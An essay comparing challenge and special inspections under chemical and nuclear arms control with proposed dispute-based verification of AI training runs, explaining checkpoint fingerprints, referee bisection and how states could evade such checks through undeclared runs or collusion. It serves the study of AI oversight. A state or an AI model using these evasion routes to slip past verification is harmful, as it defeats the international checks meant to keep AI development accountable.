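# Challenge inspections in arms control as a precedent for dispute-based AI verification

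## What a training dispute and a challenge inspection have in common

A challenge inspection is an inspection of a named site in another state, requested by a treaty member that suspects a violation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, have had the right to request one since the treaty entered into force in April 1997, but none appears to have done so. Some proposals for checking AI development work similarly. A state or company would declare a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), and other parties would accept the declaration without checking it in detail unless one of them disputed it. Whether such an arrangement could restrain rival states depends on whether a state that doubts its rival's declaration would formally dispute it.

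### How a dispute over a training run proceeds

An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, its weights. Training changes these weights in a great many small steps. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of data, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Training with the same initial weights, data and procedure should produce the same model, so anyone can check a claim that a model came from a particular run by repeating that run. But this takes about as much computation as the original run. Cryptographic proofs would let a checker confirm the result without repeating the run, but they require far more computation. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

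Dispute-based verification reduces the work of verification by checking only what the parties disagree about. Arun and colleagues designed their protocol for a client who pays several computing firms to do the same training job. It builds on refereed delegation, a method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, complete copies of the weights and the other numbers that training carries from one step to the next. For each checkpoint, the developer hands over a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data. Changing even one number in the checkpoint would change the fingerprint, so the developer cannot later substitute a different history. A second party performs the same run and fingerprints its own checkpoints. If the two final fingerprints match, there is no dispute to resolve.

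If the two parties' final fingerprints differ, they go to a referee. Suppose the run has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps. The parties agree on the state before the first step and disagree on the state after the last, so at some step they started with identical numbers and finished with different ones. To find that step, the referee asks each party for its fingerprint at the midpoint, step 524,288. If the fingerprints match, the referee searches the later half. If they differ, the referee searches the earlier half. Either way, the parties agree at the start of the remaining half and disagree at its end, so the referee can ask for fingerprints at its midpoint and halve it again. After ten rounds 1,024 steps remain, and after 20 rounds one remains. The referee recomputes that step from the agreed starting state and sees whose result it matches. Because N steps take log₂ N rounds, a run twice as long needs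 only one more round.

Arun and colleagues split the disputed steps into more than two parts each round instead of halving them. Fingerprints are so short that each party can send dozens at a time, and splitting into 32 parts would finish the example in four rounds. Their referee also keeps narrowing the dispute inside the last step, which is itself a chain of thousands of operations, until it reaches a single operation such as a matrix multiplication. If the parties disagree about which operation belongs at that point in the model, the referee can look it up in the agreed description without computing anything.

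The guarantee requires that honest parties can reproduce a run down to the last digit. Different chips often fail to do this, because computers round after every addition and different chips add the same numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which slows the run somewhat. The referee also needs the initial weights and the training data. A client who ordered the job has these, but a state would consider them secret. Finally, at least one party must be honest. If every party reports the same false result, no dispute arises, and if they all report different false results, the referee ends up accepting one of them. When a state in a two-sided agreement lies about its own run, the honest party has to be its rival. The rival would have to repeat the run, or have a machine that both sides trust repeat it, and then be willing to announce a mismatch.

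### Routine, challenge and special inspections

Arms control has long experience with that kind of willingness, across several types of inspection. The most common type, the routine inspection of declared sites, requires none of it, because sites are chosen by schedule or at random and a visit accuses nobody. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material to peaceful uses, makes inspections of this type. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) gives their purposes: to confirm that a state's reports agree with its records, to verify where its nuclear material is and how much there is, and to investigate material that the accounts cannot explain. Some of these inspections take place on randomly chosen dates, and some without notice. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention,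 also routinely inspects declared chemical sites.

A challenge inspection starts with a suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may request an inspection of any facility or location under another member's control, to take place "anywhere without delay". The requesting state must supply the information behind its concern. The OPCW sends the inspectors, and the inspected state must let them establish the facts, though it may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty (a practice called managed access). *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) called the challenge inspection a "safety net" beneath the routine system, for finding what states had hidden in undeclared facilities.

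In the nuclear system, the IAEA itself requests special inspections. It may seek one when it considers the information it has, including the state's explanations and the findings of routine inspections, insufficient to do its job. It may also seek one to verify a special report filed by the state, even if nobody suspects a violation. The agency consults the state first, and it describes any access to additional locations as obtained in agreement with the state. The IAEA has formally invoked this power twice.

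Challenge inspections, most special inspections and training disputes all leave the detailed check undone until someone raises a doubt. Opening every building in a country, or recomputing every step of every training run, would cost too much and expose too much sensitive information, so the parties rely on routine information and reserve the detailed check for cases of doubt. As a result, outsiders learn little when nobody disputes a declared run. They cannot tell whether a rival checked the declaration and found it true, never checked it, or found it false and said nothing.

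The procedures differ more in how they end. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes the finding of a violation as a political process in which inspectors supply facts and the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, plays the central part. In a training dispute, a referee recomputes an operation and gets a number. This is an advantage, but it applies only after a state has decided to start the dispute.

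### Doubts that a dispute can and cannot reach

A state may doubt that a rival has described a declared run correctly, or that the rival has declared everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework on this distinction, asking a verifier to confirm that declarations are both correct and complete. Correctness covers accuracy and compliance. A developer may misreport how it produced a model, or it may report everything truthfully and still break a rule, for instance by training on prohibited biological data. Checking completeness means finding unreported work in known data centres and finding data centres that nobody has reported.

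A dispute protocol deals with accuracy. It shows whether a declared computation gives the declared result. A truthful declaration of a forbidden run would pass, and a run that nobody declared has no fingerprints to compare. The gap matters because, as Baker and colleagues argue, a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the violation that it is least likely to be caught committing. Suppose disputes exposed 99 of every 100 false descriptions while other measures found 30 of every 100 hidden clusters of AI chips. A state set on cheating would hide a cluster, and the regime would catch it about 30 times in 100. (The argument leaves out small violations of several kinds that add up to a large one.)

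Nuclear inspectors had to learn the same distinction after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in states that had accepted comprehensive safeguards. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a 1997 model agreement that gave inspectors wider access. Incomplete declarations remain a problem in chemical weapons control too. In May 2026 an OPCW team in Syria found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, as Global Issues reported in *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta massacre* (2026).

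Challenge inspections are an awkward precedent for dispute-based AI verification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit declared sites without waiting for an accusation, and challenge inspections exist mainly for undeclared sites. Dispute-based verification relies on accusations to check declared training runs, where arms control uses routine checks, and it does not cover undeclared runs. The convention's record therefore provides little evidence of how well a dispute protocol would cover violations, but it is relevant to whether states accuse one another when a treaty relies on them to do so.

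### Why a right to challenge may go unused

States may rarely or never use a right to challenge for at least five possible reasons. If the right is deterring violations, the lack of challenges is good news. Under any of the other explanations, violations may be going unchallenged.

1. The right deters violations. A state that could face inspectors anywhere at short notice may decide against cheating, which leaves nothing to challenge. IAEA lists deterrence among the objectives of safeguards and calls it "essentially non-quantifiable". If deterrence were the whole story, though, suspicions should be rare as well. By 2002, as Tucker records, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Neither accuser requested an inspection. An accusation is no proof of a violation, and states can make one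 for show, but these cases do not look like a world without suspicion.

2. Accusing costs too much. A state that names a site may reveal how it came to know about it. The accused may answer with a challenge of its own, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser. Tucker expected political considerations, the protection of intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory inspection to influence when a first request came. The treaty adds a formal risk, since the Executive Council may consider whether a state that abused the right should bear some of the expense.

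3. States have cheaper substitutes. They can ask a suspected violator for an explanation, bilaterally or through the Executive Council, and the treaty gives it ten days to answer. Trapp reports that the OPCW treated many administrative failures as "implementation deficiencies" because the label of non-compliance would have caused political animosity. Some substitutes are not cheap at all. A week after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

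4. An inspection would not settle the matter. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more, and Tucker thought inspectors unlikely to find filled munitions. A pattern of discrepancies was the more realistic result, and a determined government can dispute a pattern. This is where a training dispute compares best, because the referee's recomputation has one right answer, provided that the parties can reproduce the run exactly.

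5. The accused has protection. Allies may vote against any finding of a violation, or the accused may refuse access and suffer nothing for it. Trapp describes how the use of chemical weapons in Syria and in Salisbury, England, polarised the OPCW's decision-making bodies. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption has force only if other states then act on it. A developer that declined to produce its checkpoints would put the same choice to its rivals.

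## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a right to challenge that no state has used

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of another member without an ally's support, a court order or proof. No request is on record from the treaty's entry into force in 1997 to late 2026, though members have accused one another of making, hiding and using chemical weapons throughout that time. A challenge inspection could hardly have happened in secret, because the OPCW must send the final report to every member. A request that the Executive Council stopped would be less visible, since only the states concerned must be told, but the Council's 41 members would still have known.

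### How a challenge would proceed

The right to request a challenge inspection under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention extends to places that a member controls outside its own territory. Cuba could therefore have requested an inspection of the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

Members disagree about whether a state must consult the state it accuses before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have held that it must first exhaust every form of consultation. The European Union disagrees, and the text favours its reading: states "should, whenever possible" try to clarify doubts first, "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. The drafters originally wrote that states "shall make every effort", then weakened the wording. Consultation would also warn the accused state. If the accuser asks for clarification through the Council, it may call for a special session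 of all the members if doubts remain after 60 days, which would give the accused state two months to move anything it was hiding.

The request goes to the Council and to the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. It must name the accused state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the treaty provisions in doubt and the information behind the concern. The exact location can follow later, but the accused state must receive it at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* of the treaty's Verification Annex, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for what happens next.

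| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of receiving the request | The Council may vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The accused state learns of the request and the site |
| Within 12 hours of landing | The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours of landing | The accused state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
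| Within 36 hours of landing | The inspectors reach the site |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The inspectors get inside the perimeter |
| The next 84 hours at most | The inspection, unless the accused state agrees to extend it |
| Within 30 days of the inspection's end | The inspectors submit their final report |

The Council's voting rule favours the accuser. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the Council's members, 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, but the threshold stays at 31, so an abstention or absence helps the accuser as much as a vote for the inspection. If the accuser sits on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as at least ten other members don't vote to block it.

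The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can delay it. It may reject the perimeter that the accuser has drawn around the site and propose a larger one, which must contain all of the original. It has up to 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the site and up to 72 more to argue about the boundary, which together make up the 108 hours. With the 12 hours' notice, the state has about five days between learning of the request and letting anyone in.

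Several rules limit what the accused state can do with those days. The inspectors may watch the exits, search departing vehicles and take samples of air and soil in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. But recording of departures need not begin until 12 hours after the inspectors land, which may be a full day after the accused state hears of the request, and inspectors may never search people or private cars leaving the site. A state could not empty a warehouse of filled bombs unnoticed after the inspectors arrived, but it could send out documents, samples and small equipment.

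Once the inspectors are inside, managed access governs what they see. The accused state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. It must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud. It may not use these measures to hide a violation.

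The accused state may restrict laboratory analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's three lists, known as schedules. This restriction would have mattered a great deal in Syria because chlorine is on none of the lists. Industry uses chlorine too widely for it to be listed, although using it as a weapon violates the treaty. Inspectors bound by the restriction could sample a store of chlorine cylinders and report that they had found no listed chemical. They could still see the cylinders, if nobody had moved them, and ask what they were for.

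The inspectors' final report contains their factual findings and their judgement of how well the accused state cooperated. The Council then considers whether a violation occurred, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser therefore knows in advance that the Council will review its conduct and may consider charging it for the inspection.

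At this stage the voting rules favor the accused. Trapp explains that the Council ordinarily decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. An accuser can start an inspection with ten sympathetic or indifferent colleagues, but it needs 28 votes for a finding that the accused broke the treaty. An accused state with 14 allies on the Council can therefore block that finding, whatever the inspectors saw.

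### How "anytime, anywhere" became managed access

In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in a draft treaty that Vice President George H. W. Bush presented in Geneva. The proposal carried little risk while the Soviet Union seemed certain to refuse it. But in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections, and American officials had to consider that foreign inspectors might enter sites unrelated to chemical weapons, such as intelligence facilities and aircraft plants. In 1991 the United States, Australia, Britain and Japan proposed letting the inspected state limit access, an approach the British had tested at their own military sites.

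The final text reflects both positions. Article IX provides for an inspection "anywhere without delay", but Part X allows a delay of up to five days and calls for the "greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and seizures. The wording on constitutional limits closely fits American law. In 1998 the US Congress went further and passed a law allowing the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, an exception the treaty does not contain.

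The compromise allowed states with many secrets to join, but it reduced what an accuser could expect to learn. That alone does not explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection, since an accuser would still learn far more from such an inspection than from outside the site.

### Accusations that never became requests

**Iran and the United States.** In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tons of chemical agent in breach of the treaty. That quantity implies factories and stores, which are what challenge inspections are for, but Washington made only public statements. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Jonathan Greengarden reports Tucker's explanation that the Americans may have been reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind the accusation. Accusations against Iran have continued. In February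 2026 Andrea Stricker and Gregory Koblentz called for an immediate investigation into allegations that the Iranian government had used chemical weapons on protesters, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a collection of commentary from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

**Cuba and the United States.** Cuba also made its accusation over Guantánamo Bay without requesting a challenge inspection. Because the site was on its own island, Cuba had less reason to worry about exposing intelligence sources than a state accusing a distant rival. But a request would still have meant asking for inspectors to enter an American military base.

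In March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and gave it about a day to explain, but Russia objected that the treaty allows ten days. Britain then asked the OPCW for technical assistance, and the organisation's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain and its allies expelled Russian diplomats.

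**Navalny, 2020.** Germany followed the same course after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Siberia and went to Berlin for treatment. The OPCW confirmed a nerve agent of the same family. In October 2021, 45 members put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, and Russia replied with questions of its own. None of these disputes came closer to a challenge inspection, but the states that asked did not go beyond consultation. Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. According to FDD, five European states, including Britain, France and Sweden, issued a joint statement in February 2026 accusing Russia of killing him with a chemical weapon.

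Challenge inspections are poorly suited to investigating poisonings. The physical evidence was in the victims' blood and, in the Salisbury case, on a door handle in England, so laboratories could identify the substance without Russian consent. To request an inspection, Britain or Germany would have had to name a building in Russia, and a laboratory that makes a few grams of poison is small and easy to clean. Both countries relied on laboratory analysis instead.

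Ukraine and Russia have accused each other of violating the Convention during their war. In July 2025 Ukraine asked for a new investigative mechanism at the OPCW. Stricker (2025) urged the United States to consider supporting a special monitoring mechanism for Ukraine, and to press the Council to give Russia 90 days to show compliance or lose its voting rights. Russia has repeatedly claimed that Ukraine makes and uses toxic substances, and Stricker called all its past claims groundless. Фенин (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that Moscow would present more material at the OPCW's November 2026 session and expected the organisation's experts to visit in 2027. Neither government has asked for a challenge inspection of the other, although they are at war and have little goodwill left to protect.

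The United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war and imposed sanctions in 2025 and 2026. Sudan denied the accusation and offered to receive visits. The host of an invited visit can choose the places and dates and can withdraw the offer, which it cannot do in a challenge inspection. The United States could have tested Sudan's offer by requesting a challenge inspection of a specific site under Article IX, but it did not.

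In most of these disputes, the accuser preferred a measure whose outcome it controlled. A government decides for itself when to issue a statement, expel diplomats or impose sanctions, and on what evidence. If it requests a challenge inspection, it leaves that decision to the inspectors and then to the Council.

### Syria's special inspection regime

Syria looks like the hardest case for the view that the right to challenge works. It held undeclared weapons, it used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining the treaty, and its accusers included powerful states with good intelligence. Greengarden cites a count of 336 chemical attacks during the civil war, about 98 percent of them attributed to Bashar al-Assad's government.

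Syria joined the convention under threat of military action. The United States prepared to strike after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed about 1,400 people on 21 August 2013. Russia urged Syria to accept the treaty instead, and Syria did so on 14 September. It declared 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons, the last of which left the country in June 2014. One of the inspectors said the operation's weakness was that everything they knew about had gone, but they knew only what Syria had told them.

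Members had an easier route to inspections in Syria than Article IX. The OPCW Council's decision of 27 September 2013, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons*, required Syria to give OPCW staff an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites". It also required them to inspect, as soon as possible, any further site that a member identified as part of the Syrian weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the inspection unwarranted or the members settled the matter by consultation. The Council declared that the decision set no precedent.

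An accuser ran fewer risks using this route than using Article IX. The decision contains no 84-hour limit, no vote in which 31 members could stop the inspection, and no review of whether the accuser had abused its right. Only the Director-General could stop an inspection of a named site. A state that suspected a particular Syrian building had little reason to invoke Article IX while this route was open, so the absence of a formal challenge to Syria is weaker evidence that states are unwilling to accuse than it first appears.

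Members may not have made full use of the easier route. In 2016 the Council itself ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a research centre outside Damascus that belonged to the agency running Syria's weapons programme. Access was supposed to be "unfettered". The OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to deploy, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds. The team arrived on 25 February and did not see every area. Under Part X, Syria would have had about five days to let inspectors in, rather than the five weeks it took. Article IX would also have required Syria to record vehicles leaving the site.

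### The strikes of April 2018

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at Barzah. The OPCW had inspected Barzah twice, most recently in November 2017, and reported finding no listed chemicals in its samples and no activity inconsistent with the treaty.

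Greengarden argues that the coalition that struck Syria should have requested a challenge inspection instead. He points out that it evidently had its targets' coordinates. Videos and witness accounts were public, so it could have justified the request without exposing secret sources. He lists twelve Council members that had condemned Syria and supported the strikes, including the three that carried them out, which was enough to keep the Council from stopping the request. To reduce the risk of retaliation, he proposes that several states file jointly, and he expects the Council to reject a baseless counter-request.

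On paper, a challenge inspection looks like a realistic alternative to the missile strikes. If the coalition had requested one on 8 April and the inspectors had landed the next day, the convention's timetable would have required Syria to admit them to Barzah by about 14 April, the day the missiles hit.

The plan had weaknesses. Greengarden himself thinks Syria might have refused to cooperate, which he believes would have permanently damaged the right to challenge. He also suspects that Barzah held chlorine, which Syria could have asked the inspectors not to test for. Security was also poor. The OPCW team sent to investigate the Douma attack had the Syrian government's agreement, but could not enter the town until almost a week after reaching the country.

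An inspection that found nothing would have helped Assad. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that Russia would use such a result to discredit the OPCW. Greengarden answers that the accuser could always request another inspection, since the treaty sets no limit on requests. That is legally correct, but a second request after a clean report would be harder to defend against a charge of abuse.

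The coalition governments also wanted to punish an attack and discourage another, and inspecting one research centre would have done neither directly. The strikes may not have discouraged further attacks for long. A year earlier, after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States had fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base. Aircraft were taking off from it again within hours, and the Douma attack still followed.

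### Investigations of use in place of inspections

The OPCW and the United Nations responded to Syria by creating new bodies. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to question Syria about gaps in its declaration. The same year it created the Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but not to identify who had used them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, the Syrian government had asked for that limit.

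The Security Council filled part of the gap in August 2015 with the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the United Nations ran together to identify those responsible. In seven reports it attributed four cases to Assad's armed forces. Russia then vetoed an extension of its mandate. In June 2018, two months after Douma, the treaty's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name perpetrators itself, and the organisation created the Investigation and Identification Team. The team published its fifth report in January 2026, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), and attributed an attack on Kafr Zita in October 2016 to the Syrian air force. In an earlier report, it had blamed Islamic State for an attack on Marea in September 2015.

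Unlike a challenge inspection, these bodies could interview witnesses, test samples from victims and identify the Syrian air force units responsible for attacks. A standing team could also open an investigation without any one government having to accuse Syria and put its own intelligence and reputation behind the request. The bodies' findings supported the members' decision in 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

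The attribution investigations were a poor substitute for challenge inspections in one respect. They began after an attack had happened, whereas a challenge inspection can look for weapons that may be in storage and that nobody has yet used. For more than a decade the OPCW reported that it could not confirm Syria's declaration as accurate and complete, while the attribution teams continued to document past attacks.

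### What inspectors found after Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW in. In May 2026 its inspectors found munitions, including dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, at what the organisation called high-priority undeclared locations (Associated Press, 2026). When Syria joined the treaty, it had said that its chemical weapons were at 26 locations. SNHR reports more than 70 munitions, chemicals for making sarin, and 18 arrests. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that, besides the Ghouta-type rockets, the find included weapons of the types that Assad's forces had used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

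The finds confirm that Syria was lying, as members widely believed. Members had a right to demand an inspection anywhere, but the fact that none challenged Syria was no sign that it had nothing to hide.

It is less certain that a challenge would have exposed the weapons. Syria's representative told the Security Council that his government had arranged 32 visits by OPCW staff and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Even with that help, the discovery came almost a year and a half after Assad's fall. Under a hostile government, a challenge team would have had 84 hours at one site, and the accuser would have had to name the right site first. In 2018 American officials believed that the remaining stocks were scattered far beyond the places the United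 States had bombed, some in schools and apartment buildings.

Part of the delay had other causes. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, reported that the OPCW evacuated its team in March 2026 after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said that Israeli air strikes on chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall had also complicated the search. He did not believe that Syria would ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

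Even finding the bombs and rockets did not persuade everyone. At the Security Council, Russia's representative told supporters of the OPCW to "cool their ardour" and called for careful, depoliticised verification of the finds. Russia had protected Assad for years, and it reacted this way after Syria's new government had confirmed the weapons. A challenge in 2018 would have produced weaker evidence for a Council in which Russia and its partners had votes.

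The clean-up has continued. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Some of the outside pressure has gone. In June 2025 the United States took 266 employees of Syria's chemical weapons research centre off its sanctions list without explanation (Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep, *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad’s Chemical Weapons Scientists?*, 2026).

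### Whether an unused right still deters

John Bolton, then the US State Department's senior official for arms control, argued in 2002 that the mere existence of the right to challenge could deter violations. A government planning a secret factory has to consider that inspectors could arrive at 12 hours' notice, even if they have never come before. It may hide the work at greater cost, keep it smaller or give it up. The OPCW's records would not show any of these decisions.

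Routine inspections cannot explain such caution at undeclared sites, because all of the about 6,600 that the OPCW carried out between 1997 and October 2017 were at sites that members had declared. If the threat of exposure deters work at undeclared sites, that threat must come partly from national intelligence and partly from the possibility of a challenge inspection.

Tucker took the opposite view of disuse. He argued in 2001 that the longer states left the right unused, the more politically charged the first request would be and the more proof others would demand from the accuser. Eventually the right would lose its credibility. His argument is plausible. A request in 1998 would have been the first trial of a new procedure, but the accused could present a request in 2026 as a hostile break with almost three decades of restraint. The first accuser would also have to argue over questions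 that practice has never settled, such as whether consultation must come first and how much information a request must contain.

Syria counts against Bolton's view more than for it. Assad's government joined the treaty, accepted inspection rights broader than those in Article IX, kept part of its stock and went on using chemical weapons. If the broader rights did not restrain it, the ordinary one is unlikely to have done so. But Assad was fighting for survival with Russia's protection, and a government with more to lose from exposure might have behaved differently. The case shows that a right to inspect can fail to deter a determined violator, but not how many less determined governments it has deterred.

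This kind of deterrent also depends on the OPCW being able to send inspectors. Part X allows a state to ask the Director-General, before filing a request, whether the OPCW can act on it at once. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, called the situation "precarious", and the OPCW might have to pause its work on destroying weapons in Syria. A month earlier, Koblentz (2026) had warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons. A government could take these reports into account when judging the risk of a surprise inspection.

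## Special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency

A government that suspects a rival of secret nuclear work has to persuade the IAEA to request a special inspection in the agency's own name. This should remove much of the reluctance to accuse a rival, which may have kept members of the Chemical Weapons Convention from using Article IX. Yet the agency has formally used this power only twice, once at the inspected state's own request.

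### What the agreements allow

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) provides for special inspections. It is the IAEA's template for agreements with states that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 73, an inspection is special if it exceeds the agreed amount of routine inspection or involves access to places or information that routine inspectors may not see. Routine inspectors normally have access only to agreed points in declared facilities, so they cannot enter an undeclared building on suspicion alone.

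Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must consult "forthwith", after which the agency may obtain additional access "in agreement with the State". Unlike the chemical treaty, the template sets no deadline, so it does not define when consultation has failed. Notice of the inspectors' arrival is normally part of the consultation, so the state always knows that they want to come and where.

If the state disagrees that more access is necessary, it can take the question to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, or to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Under paragraph 18, the Board may decide that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, and call on the state to act without delay, even while arbitration continues. If the state still refuses, the Board may find under paragraph 19 that the agency cannot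 rule out a diversion, and report the state to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off technical assistance, but it cannot force entry to a site.

For two decades the agency made little use of these powers and concentrated on the material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered an extensive secret weapons programme in Iraq, which according to the Congressional Research Service (2017) had gone "virtually undetected" by annual inspections of the country's declared facilities. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could make special inspections at undeclared places, though it expected them to be rare.

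### Romania asks, North Korea refuses

Romania was the easy case because its new government was exposing its predecessor and had nothing to fear from the result. That government, which had replaced the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, asked the agency in 1992 to investigate his regime's nuclear activities. Inspectors learned that a laboratory at Pitești had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 without reporting it. The agency treats 8 kilograms, 80,000 times as much, as roughly enough for a bomb. The Board found that Romania had broken its agreement and informed the Security Council, which had no reason to act.

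North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors then wiped dust from equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Plutonium made in a reactor contains the isotope plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The dust gave several dates, and the agency concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The declared plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly left over from separating it.

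Nuclear waste could show how much plutonium North Korea had made, which the dust could not. The United States gave the agency satellite photographs of two undeclared sites near the reprocessing plant that appeared to hold such waste. North Korea had covered one site with earth and planted trees on top. It told the inspectors that both sites were military.

On 9 February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of the two sites, and North Korea refused. Later that month the Board saw the American photographs in a closed session. On 25 February it declared access "essential and urgent" and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT after the required 90 days' notice. It accused the agency of partiality and objected to a joint American and South Korean military exercise.

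On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to report North Korea to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against. In May the Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods that would have shown how the reactor had operated. The United States prepared sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang and brought back an offer to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea stopped its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement postponed the agency's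 full investigation of North Korea's past nuclear activities until much of the reactor project was complete. It collapsed in 2002, and the investigation never took place. When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, inspectors had still not sampled the two sites.

The procedure worked well until the refusal. The agency found a discrepancy through its own measurements, used a member's intelligence to choose the sites, and made the accusation in its own name with the Board's support. The sites were well chosen, since samples of the waste could probably have settled how much plutonium was missing. The Security Council was unwilling to punish the refusal, and the United States then agreed to postpone the inspection in exchange for a freeze on new production. That may have been a sensible bargain, but it showed other governments that a state could refuse a special inspection and then negotiate.

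### Syria's bombed reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. In April 2008 the United States published evidence that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. Neither Israel nor the United States had given the agency this information before the bombing, when an inspection could have found a reactor. By the time inspectors made their only visit, in June 2008, Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building.

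The inspectors' samples nevertheless contained particles of processed uranium that did not come from Syria's declared stock. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely. It asked to return and to visit three other sites that might have been connected to the building, but Syria refused.

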